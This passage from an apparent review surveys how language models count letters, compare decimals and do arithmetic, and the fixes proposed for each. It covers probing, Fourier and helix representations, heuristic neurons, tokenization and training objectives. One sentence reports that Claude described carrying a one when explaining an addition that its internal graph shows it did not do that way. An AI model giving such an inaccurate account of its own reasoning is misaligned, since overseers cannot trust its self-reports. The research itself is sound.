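Similar questions arise when models count whole items. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how many animals of one kind a passage mentioned. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly, but the model's freely written answers were right only 7.2% of the time. Garcia argues that the direction encoding the count is nearly at right angles to the rows of the output matrix that score the digits, so it barely affects the digit scores. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles.

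His repairs are a better test of whether the output rows were the obstacle. Retraining only the output rows for the nine digits raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among digits, but accuracy was 0% when it wrote freely. Training a small adapter on the attention layers raised free-writing accuracy to 83.1%. The output rows therefore can't have been the only obstacle. The repair that worked was fine-tuning on counting examples, which an engineer might well have tried without looking inside the model.

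Tokenization doesn't explain every counting error. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that model families give different wrong totals for identical lists, and that lists whose words split into more tokens are sometimes easier to count. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), probes recovered the count of a repeated token more precisely on prompts the model answered wrongly than on those it answered correctly. For ordinary words, missing information about letters seems to cause a minority of wrong counts. Nobody has cleanly separated the rest into cases where the model has the information but doesn't use it and cases where it uses the information but miscounts.

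### Why 9.11 can come out larger than 9.8

Many models have also ranked 9.11 above 9.8 or 9.9. Tokenizers commonly split such numbers at the decimal point, so the model receives "11" and "8" as separate units, and 11 is the larger whole number.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, offered an internal diagnosis in October 2024 using a tool called Monitor. Monitor groups the neurons most active on a prompt by what they usually respond to, and lets the user switch a group off. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got the comparison between 9.8 and 9.11 wrong, the active groups included neurons for Bible verses and dates. This makes sense, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. With these neurons switched off, the model gave the right answer.

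That shows the neurons can affect the answer. It is weaker evidence that a confusion with Bible verses caused the error. The question has only two likely answers, so anything that disturbs the model enough to flip its choice will look like a repair. Switching off the same number of unrelated neurons would help test for this, as would counting how many previously correct comparisons the original change breaks. A reader commenting on Transluce's launch announcement described a similar fix. Llama had found no "rs" in "berry", but answered correctly once the reader suppressed neurons related to Indian currency, for which "Rs" is an abbreviation. Asking about "the letter r" instead would be an easy way to check whether confusion with the abbreviation caused the error.

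Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the same Llama model misjudged which of 9.8 and 9.11 is larger in a question-and-answer format but got it right in a plainer one. Copying the output of layer 10's attention from the plain format into the failing one corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials. But he ran the model at temperature 0, where repeating a prompt should give the same output, so these are close to a single trial. Only two of the five pairs of numbers he tested produced the error, and the patch fixed one of them. The patch also needs activations from a run that already gets the answer right, so it isn't a usable repair.

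Sandoval concludes that even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison. This is hard to believe, since the numbering of heads is largely arbitrary.

It is also unclear whether the model has the correct comparison available internally. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), probes on higher layers identified the larger of two numbers over 95% of the time, but they did worse on close pairs. Comparing separate estimates of each number's size was no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other, and 9.8 and 9.11 differ by less than 8%.

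### Repairs

The simplest repair is to have the model spell the word before counting. Each letter then becomes a separate piece of text that later steps can attend to. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly after listing its letters, and that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did so in about 22 seconds without being asked to list them. This works only if the model spells the word correctly and separates the letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) found that GPT-4 still made consistent errors on words of 3 to 10 letters when it reasoned step by step.

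Another option is to change the tokens at run time, without retraining. Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models 20 benchmarks with the text split at random or into single characters. The models kept most of their accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy kept, random splits | Accuracy kept, single characters | Change on CUTE, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | −8.8 points |
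| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | −15.3 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | −5.7 points |

Splitting prompts into single characters improved Llama's letter counting by 7 points and its descriptions of code by 14, on tasks that Zheng and colleagues had built to favour such splitting. But it lowered Llama's score on CUTE by 15 points, even though that benchmark tests spelling and character manipulation, so splitting every prompt this way would be a mistake. The method also fails on base models, which produced garbled text with doubled letters. Zheng and colleagues think these models treat the odd splits as misspellings and imitate them, and they traced other models' ability to handle the splits to instruction tuning.

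Developers can also vary the splits during training. In BPE-dropout, the tokenizer randomly skips some merges, so the model sees "strawberry" split in many different ways and has more chances to learn which letters each piece contains. Tang and colleagues cite this as a way to make models more tolerant of unusual splits, and Acharya and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sims and colleagues in which it improved fine-grained processing of word parts. *Models In a Spelling Bee*, however, found that putting spelling directly into the embeddings before training made no significant difference to how language models converged.

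Byte-level models read text one byte at a time instead of in learned tokens, so they process "strawberry" as ten units. This removes the problems of hidden letters and undertrained word-pieces, but the longer sequences slow down training. The model would still have to count, and Llama's 73.5% accuracy with visible letters suggests that some errors would remain. A model trained on bytes from the start would presumably do better than one that rarely saw single characters in training.

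### Whether current models still make these errors

By November 2025, the leading chat models answered the plain strawberry question correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from that month in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still failed on small variations, such as misspelled or made-up words. The screenshots are a selection from a few attempts to elicit errors, so they don't give an error rate. They also predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so they don't show whether the newest models still make these mistakes.

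The numbers for open models are firmer. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one of Tang and colleagues' repetition, spelling and length tests on 11.86% of its vocabulary. The figure doesn't show how many of those tokens the model misspelled, because failing either of the other two tests also counts.

Internal diagnosis probably had little to do with the improvement in chat models. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents signs from January 2026 that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question, which would explain why the original wording works and variations fail. Reasoning models also improved by writing out the letters, a method that requires knowing how tokenizers work but not access to activations. Developers rarely publish the reasons for their training choices, so internal diagnosis may have contributed without being reported.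 But o1-preview was already spelling words out in 2024, before Datta and colleagues and Acharya and colleagues published their detailed internal studies of letter counting, and neither study tested a repair.

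## How language models do arithmetic, and where the computation fails

Splitting numbers into several tokens is probably why language models judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8, but models also make mistakes with numbers that have their own token. GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, has a token for every whole number up to 361, yet it gets nearly a fifth of two-digit additions wrong. To explain such errors, researchers first had to work out how models add. In 2024 and 2025 they published four detailed accounts, each describing a somewhat different way that models compute sums such as 36 + 59.

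Studies largely agree on where in the network arithmetic happens. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used causal mediation analysis, a family of methods that includes activation patching, to trace information through models answering arithmetic questions. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that information takes a similar route through Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, the equals sign, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer there. A probe could read the answer at that position only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. These findings locate the calculation but don't show what the MLPs compute. They might look up memorised sums, carry digits as children learn to, or do something else.

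### Waves and circles

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then used the logit lens to see which answers each layer made more likely. The scores for possible answers rose and fell in regular waves along the number line. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while other layers raised the scores of numbers with the right last digit or numbers close to 108.

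Zhou and colleagues call the internal dimensions that carry these waves Fourier features, after the technique for splitting a signal into waves of different lengths. Long waves, with periods of up to 520, give the rough size of the answer. The strongest short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, give its remainder, such as whether it is odd and which digit it ends in.

In an idealised version of 36 + 59, every wave peaks at 95, and a candidate answer *n* gets

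score(n) = Σ A_T × cos(2π(n − 95)/T), summed over the periods T

where A_T is the height of the wave with period T. Suppose all the heights are 1. The waves of period 2, 5 and 10 together give 95 a score of 3 and 94 a score of about 0.1, so they separate neighbours very well. But they also give 3 to both 85 and 105. A wave of period 520 scores 1 at 95 and 0.993 at 85, so it barely helps to choose between them. Real models combine several long waves of different heights, but a system like this should find it hardest to tell apart numbers that differ by ten.

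To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs and measured accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Short (remainder) | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The errors also changed as expected. Removing long waves from the MLPs made answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. When short waves were removed from attention instead, answers were off by less than 6.

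Models seem to learn the waves during pretraining, as part of their number embeddings. GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch, but it reached 100% in all five runs when it started with pretrained embeddings. The filters show that the model depends on both kinds of wave, but they don't show how it turns the waves for 36 and 59 into waves for 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a way. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They approximate the vector for a number *a* as a fixed matrix multiplied by nine values:

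a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value places the number on a line, and each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle that takes T steps to go round. A line and a circle together make a helix, which gives the representation its name. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as people add hours on a clock face, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm.

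On the circle of ten, each unit is 36°. The number 36 therefore sits at 216°, the position for a last digit of 6, and 59 sits at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position for a last digit of 5. The other circles work the same way:

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
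| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The line rules out 195. Errors in angle also matter less on the small circles. An error of 10° is about a quarter of a unit on the circle of ten but almost three units on the circle of 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated that adding along a line fitted to GPT-J's number vectors would give the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums under 100, while GPT-J itself was right over 80% of the time.

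Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a problem with the wrong first number and patching in the helix approximation of the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real vector, so the helix's nine values reproduced about 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

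In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for number tokens. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the tested sums right. Replacing those neurons' inputs with values from a helix-based formula preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

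It is still unclear how the MLPs combine the two helices. Adding two vectors doesn't add their angles. For example, adding equal-length vectors at 216° (the digit 6) and 324° (the digit 9) gives a vector at 270°, which would mean a last digit of 7.5. To get the correct digit, 5, at 180°, the model has to do something like multiplying sines and cosines, as in cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it does, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. The helix also doesn't fully describe how the model represents numbers. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, it captured less than a general-purpose statistical summary of the same vectors.

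### Rules of thumb and parallel paths

Nikankin and colleagues examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that they do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, or heuristics, rather than by following a single algorithm. They treat each important neuron as a heuristic that makes certain answers more likely when its trigger is present. One neuron in Llama 3 8B fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those numbers. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the scores of sums in the nineties and another those of multiples of five. Each would add a little to the score of 95, and together they would make it the highest.

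To measure how much of the behaviour their circuit covers, they replaced every component outside it with its average value on arithmetic prompts. On a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model made entirely of averages scores 0, the circuit scored 0.96. The 0.96 is based on the right answer's score relative to that of the highest-scoring token, so it doesn't mean the circuit explains 96% of answers. They tested only prompts the full model answered correctly.

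Within the circuit, about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, or 200 per layer, were enough to do the arithmetic. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic, counting an overlap of more than 60% as a match. That criterion is fairly loose, and silencing the neurons gives better evidence. Silencing all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. Silencing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

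Researchers at Anthropic drew an attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. On the first, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The graph has no step for carrying a one, although Claude's output described carrying when the researchers asked how it got the answer.

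The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good causal evidence for the last-digit path. But the researchers do not report how much of the model's addition the two paths explain, and they leave open what triggers addition in a citation.

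### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from describing the same mechanism in different ways. Nikankin and colleagues would count a neuron that fires when the sum is a multiple of five as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the circle of five. Similarly, a long wave, a neuron for results between 150 and 180, and a feature for sums near 92 all give the rough size of the answer. Anthropic's researchers regard their features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

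Researchers disagree about whether waves and circles are the whole mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of it. The Anthropic researchers also found features for sums that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which the periods in the helix formula can't describe. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out their mechanism mainly in GPT-J, while Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on Llama 3 8B. The helix for the sum fits Llama 3.1 8B less well, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that this model probably uses a modified method.

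The accounts also conflict over which layers compute the remainder. In Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the attention layers mostly did this, and removing the short-period waves from the MLPs lowered accuracy by less than two points. In GPT-J, the MLPs build the whole helix for the sum, including its short periods. Fine-tuning GPT-2-XL on addition may have changed how it adds, and running both tests on one model would help resolve the conflict.

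The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that one model can contain both compact general mechanisms and crude heuristics, so researchers should ask which of them handles a given task. Addition seems to involve a mixture of the two. This matters for debugging because a fault in one shared step could be repaired in one place, while weak rules spread over thousands of neurons could not.

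### What goes wrong in a wrong sum

On three of the accounts, a typical wrong answer should be off by exactly ten. The precise part of the computation determines the last digit, so the rough part only has to select among numbers ten apart. If Claude's rough estimate for 36 + 59 were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 rather than the correct 95. The heuristics account is less specific and predicts only that the model fails when too few rules apply or when the rules support the right answer too weakly.

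Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, as were 73% of those from Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and all of those from the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a person who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 also gets 85, which is off by ten, so we can't infer much about how the closed models work from this pattern alone.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether dropped carries explain GPT-J's addition errors. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. If dropped carries caused the low answers, the units digits in those sums should add up to ten or more unusually often, but they did not do so significantly more often than in the other errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore suspect the last stage, where the model converts the helix into scores for number tokens. The scores they examined rose and fell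 most strongly with a period of ten, so numbers ten away from the right answer also scored highly. Smaller numbers also tended to score higher, which would explain why answers ten too low are more common.

This diagnosis relies on elimination, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. GPT-J could also build the helix for the sum with the wrong angle on the circle of 100, which would produce errors of ten whether or not the sum involved a carry. Researchers could test for this by reading the helix at the last position in failed sums. If it already pointed to 85, the fault would lie before the final conversion.

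Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of these neurons wasn't the problem. But their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than on the correctly answered prompts. This is close to restating the failure, since a model answers wrongly partly because the right answer scores too low.

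None of these studies traced a wrong sum to a component and then corrected the sum by changing that component. The patching experiments mostly used sums that the models got right, so they are much better evidence about how models add than about why they make mistakes.

### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Researchers have a more complete diagnosis for multiplication, but for a far smaller model. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. Each had two layers with four attention heads per layer. The one trained only on problems and answers got less than 1% of products completely right, although about 81% of its digits were correct, while the other got 100% of products right.

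The successful model learned through implicit chain-of-thought training. At first its training examples included the written working. With each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The model then had to do the intermediate steps internally.

Those steps resemble long multiplication. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, and call the digits of the two factors a_i and b_j. Digit k of the answer comes from

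s_k = sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k

ĉ_k = s_k + the carry from digit k − 1

At each step k, the model writes the last digit of ĉ_k and carries the rest. For 36 × 59, the first step is 6 × 9 = 54, so it writes 4 and carries 5. The second step is 3 × 9 + 6 × 5 + 5 = 62, so it writes 2 and carries 6. The last step is 3 × 5 + 6 = 21, which gives the remaining digits of the product, 2,124.

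Because of carries, digit k depends on every product with i + j ≤ k, which Bai and colleagues call a long-range dependency. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten separate digit products. The distances are short for a language model, since the whole problem fits into a couple of dozen tokens. The prediction is difficult because it has to combine information from many earlier positions.

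The successful model handles this by storing intermediate results. At each position, heads in the first layer attend to a pair of digits and store information about the pair in that position's vector. When the model writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold information about the pairs needed for that digit. For the third digit from the right, one of these is the position of b₂, where the first layer has stored information about the pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₀, b₂). Bai and colleagues describe the stored items as partial products, but each head outputs a weighted sum of the two digits' vectors, so an MLP presumably does the multiplication.

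Two tests suggest that the failed model never learned this. Changing a single earlier digit of the problem didn't affect the scores for the middle digits of the answer as it should have. Linear probes also recovered the running sum ĉ_k much less accurately than in the successful model. So the necessary information never reaches the place where the model writes the digit. In the wrong additions, by contrast, the model usually seems to have most of the answer.

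The order in which the model learned the digits supports the same conclusion. Under ordinary training, it quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. Training kept adjusting the weights in response to errors on those digits, but accuracy stopped improving. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, where small adjustments no longer help although a much better solution exists. A plausible reason is that storing a product and retrieving it in a later layer help only when the model does both. The same small model reached 99% when they added a training objective for the running sum. This supports the diagnosis, though supplying an intermediate result could also help with other obstacles.

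It is less clear how far this applies to large models. Bai and colleagues found no improvement with 12 layers, but they cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy, so scale may matter more than it did in their comparison. They didn't examine the internals of a large pretrained model that fails at multiplication.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies in multiplication come from writing the problem as a one-dimensional sequence, not from multiplication itself. If the products of individual digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is a fair objection to treating the dependency as a property of multiplication, but a weaker one to the diagnosis of the failed transformer, which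 receives its digits in a sequence and has to combine them.

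## Fixes for arithmetic, and which of them came from mechanistic findings

Studies of models' internals have led directly to two proposed fixes for arithmetic: an embedding built from the waves that models use to add, and an extra training objective for multiplication. Neither seems to have reached a widely used model. The fixes in everyday use came either from studying only how models split numbers into tokens and the errors they made, or from general methods not designed for arithmetic.

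### Number embeddings built from waves

The waves that Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 belong to the embeddings of number tokens, so a model has them only for numbers in its vocabulary. Longer numbers arrive in pieces. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) remove this limit by calculating the embedding of any number from a formula, which makes every number a single token. For each digit, the formula supplies two values:

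cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T), where T is a power of ten

The number 4.17 needs three circles:

| Period T | Place on the circle | Angle | Values in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.17 out of 10 | 150.1° | −0.867, 0.498 |
| 1 | 0.17 out of 1 | 61.2° | 0.482, 0.876 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 out of 0.1 | 252° | −0.309, −0.951 |

In principle, the circle of ten is enough to identify the number, but 4.17 and 4.18 are only 0.36° apart on it, compared with 36° on the smallest circle. The software fills the rest of the vector with zeros and adds it to the embedding of a general "number" token. To read an answer, it takes a pair of values for each digit from the model's last vector and picks the nearest of ten positions on a circle, so it gets all the digits in one step.

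Zhou and colleagues trained models with the architecture of Llama-3.2-1B from scratch, on one kind of problem at a time:

| Number encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3.2's own tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |

FoNE reached 99% accuracy on decimal addition with 6,400 training examples, while the two token-based encodings needed 409,600. The paper's abstract claims 100% accuracy for multiplication too, but this holds only for three-digit factors. Accuracy for four-digit factors appears to be 98.56%.

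The waves clearly speed up learning, but some of this gain probably comes from giving the model all the digits at once. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving each digit one entry in the embedding, so that 567 becomes 5, 6, 7. This version reached 99.3% on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after six.

FoNE also differs from pretrained models in leaving out waves of period 2 and 5, because adding them made almost no difference. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, and embeddings can have these peaks without separating numbers well by their remainders. The experiments that filtered waves out of GPT-2-XL are therefore a better argument for FoNE than the presence of waves in the embeddings.

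FoNE did less well in an independent test. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) trained small models on several tasks at once, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models using FoNE learned to add but struggled with multiplication and division, as the researchers had predicted from the mathematics. Adding the angles that represent two numbers gives their sum, but no such shortcut exists for their product, so the network has to recover the digits, multiply them in pairs, carry, and convert the result back into angles. Encoding the logarithms of the numbers makes multiplication easy but addition hard, and an attempt to combine the two encodings failed.

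Kreitner and colleagues were testing FoNE as a competitor to their own method, BitTokens. BitTokens was nearly perfect on comparison, addition, multiplication and division. It represents a number by the 64 bits computers use to store it, plus the bits of its reciprocal to help with division. Its design came from computer arithmetic and a list of requirements for a good encoding, not from the internals of a language model. Both methods have been tried only in small research models, and Zhou and colleagues leave fitting FoNE into a pretrained model to future work.

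### A training objective for multiplication

Bai and colleagues designed their training objective to make the failed transformer gather the digit products it needed. They attached a linear predictor to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output the running sum ĉ_k for each digit of the answer. The training loss became

(error on the answer digits) + λ × (squared error on the running sums)

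The second term rewards the model for gathering those products even before it can turn them into correct digits. This raised accuracy from under 1% to 99%. The model learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, and it developed attention patterns similar to the successful model's, plus one head that attends to all the relevant digits at once.

This is the clearest case in arithmetic of a repair that follows from an internal diagnosis. But the running sum comes from long multiplication, so someone could have suggested training on it without looking inside the model. The internal study added evidence that the failed model lacked this quantity, and identified a place to attach the predictor. Attaching the predictor elsewhere, or having it predict a less relevant quantity, would show how much these findings mattered.

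*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* argues that researchers should have started with what multiplication requires and chosen a representation to suit it, instead of starting with the transformer and looking for its faults. Bai and colleagues' fix partly does this, because the quantity it teaches the model comes from the task. They acknowledge that the fix works only for multiplication. A general model would need a hand-written intermediate result for every skill it lacked, which is probably why no released model seems to be trained this way.

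### Lining up the digits

Other researchers worked from wrong answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every number of up to three digits, and their tokenizer splits longer numbers into threes from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, show what this does to 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
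| From the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

With digits grouped from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two matching tokens: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. With digits grouped from the left, the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its tokens no longer line up with theirs. The token "315" begins with the ten-thousands digit, which depends on the last digits of "830" and "352" and on a carry from the next pair of tokens.

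Adding commas to numbers forces the tokenizer to group digits from the right. On 90 problems, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, but lengthening the prompt without changing the grouping didn't help.

The errors were regular. When the answer was longer than both of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of left-grouped sums right. In nearly all the sums it got wrong, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the answer's second token, was wrong. That is where the misalignment first matters. The number of carries made little difference. Singh and Strouse reached this diagnosis through OpenAI's public interface, without access to the model's activations. Users can apply the fix by typing the numbers with commas. Asking the model to repeat the problem with commas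 before answering works almost as well.

Using one token per digit avoids the grouping problem. Older tokenizers split numbers haphazardly, with a token for 710, say, but none for 711. The developers of PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, and Mistral switched to single digits, which Singh and Strouse interpret as an attempt to remove such oddities. This is the only arithmetic-specific fix that has clearly reached major released models, though Llama 3 dropped it and has a token for every number from 0 to 999. Zhou et al. and Kreitner et al. both found that single digits gave better accuracy than larger pieces, but numbers then take up to three times as many tokens.

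A model that reads numbers one digit at a time still has to work out which digits belong in the same column. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) noticed that standard transformers struggled with long addition even after millions of examples, and that people line up the columns before they add. Their Abacus embeddings give every digit a learned vector for its place in the number. With numbers written units first, 36 + 59 = 95 becomes 63 + 95 = 59. The units digits, 6 and 9, share one position vector, and the tens digits, 3 and 5, share the next.

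McLeish and colleagues start each batch at a random position between 1 and 100, because if training numbers had at most 20 digits and always started at position 1, the vector for position 60 would never be trained. After a day of training on one GPU, a standard transformer got 92.9% of sums right on longer numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when they also reused the same layers several times and fed the input back in at each step. These models were trained only on arithmetic-style tasks, and reversed digits would be awkward in ordinary text. Released general-purpose models don't appear to use the method.

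### Writing out the steps, and using a calculator

The most widely used fixes don't depend on any theory of how models do arithmetic. One is to have the model write out its working, as with counting letters. Developers can strengthen this behavior with reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer and training rewards whatever text led to a correct one.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows on a small scale why this combination works. When only 10% or 25% of the training examples included the intermediate steps, models got almost no multiplications right if they always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy in some runs rose to about the share of examples that included the steps. Presumably the model was right whenever it happened to write out the steps.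 Reinforcement learning then made it do so consistently, and accuracy rose to 100%.

Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on nine tasks. Nearly all were excellent at comparing and adding numbers, with or without much reasoning. On multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, the models that didn't reason all scored below 60% on a measure of roughly how many leading digits are right before the first error. Models that reasoned at length did much better, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but couldn't check whether the closed models complied, so the scores may be too high.

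More recent evidence suggests a similar limit. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without written steps, most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but even frontier models fail at five-digit ones, so its tests use four-digit problems. Adding meaningless filler tokens improved Claude Opus 4.5's answers, whereas the extra tokens Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 did not help. Some newer models may therefore be able to use the extra computation even when they write nothing useful.

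Calling a calculator or running code takes less compute and gives exact results, provided the model calls the tool when it needs to and enters the right expression. Many released assistants can do this. Tool use also makes it harder to tell what models can do by themselves. Bai and colleagues note that some closed models that multiply correctly may be using tools.

### Editing the arithmetic inside a model

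A model can still write a wrong token when it works step by step. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) describe Qwen-2.5-72B calculating the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. It wrote a minus sign where it needed a plus, did everything else correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83. They collected such errors from five models, on determinants and integration by parts, and traced the choice of sign mostly to MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. In Qwen, two of these layers push the output toward a minus whichever sign is correct.

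They then subtracted a "sign direction" from the residual stream at the point where the model writes the sign. On integration by parts, this changed 13 of 14 wrong minuses to pluses in Llama-3.3-70B. The fix rate was between 24% and 70% in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, depending on the task, but close to zero in Phi-4. Phi-4 settles on the sign as late as the other models do, but over about 15 layers and with a much larger margin between the two signs. Random directions and edits to other layers had no such effect.

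The edit also breaks correct signs. In Llama, it left all 72 correct pluses alone but changed correct minuses to pluses. In Mistral, it broke both correct pluses and correct minuses. We would expect this from an edit that pushes towards plus regardless of the mathematics. To use it safely, an engineer would already have to know that a particular minus was wrong, and could then just correct the text. Agarwal and colleagues also replayed solutions the models had already written and measured only the sign, so they didn't show that changing the sign leads to a correct finished solution.

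Sandoval tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.8 by adjusting eight neurons that he blamed for the error, but the error remained at every strength he tried. He concludes that the model needs the same neurons for correct comparisons, so no edit to them could remove the error without disrupting those comparisons. However, most of the eight had nearly identical activations in the right and wrong runs. A simpler explanation is that these neurons didn't cause the error.

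A more successful approach adds new arithmetic components without repairing the old ones. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI coding agent write attention heads and MLP neurons directly into Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The agent studied how the model represents digits, designed a circuit, and calculated its weights without training on worked answers. Each new part has a gate that keeps it off unless the prompt contains the kind of problem it was built for.

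The multiplication modules got every test problem right at lengths from 13 to 20 digits, although the agent could run the model only on factors of up to 6 digits. An adapter trained on the same practice problems got about 0.5% right in that range. In the example Rivadeneira Quintero describes in most detail, the multiplication module left the model's predictions on about a million tokens of unrelated text exactly unchanged. Across all the tasks in the study, 5 of 50 sessions ran out of time without producing a module, and 4 of the 45 modules produced had small side effects.

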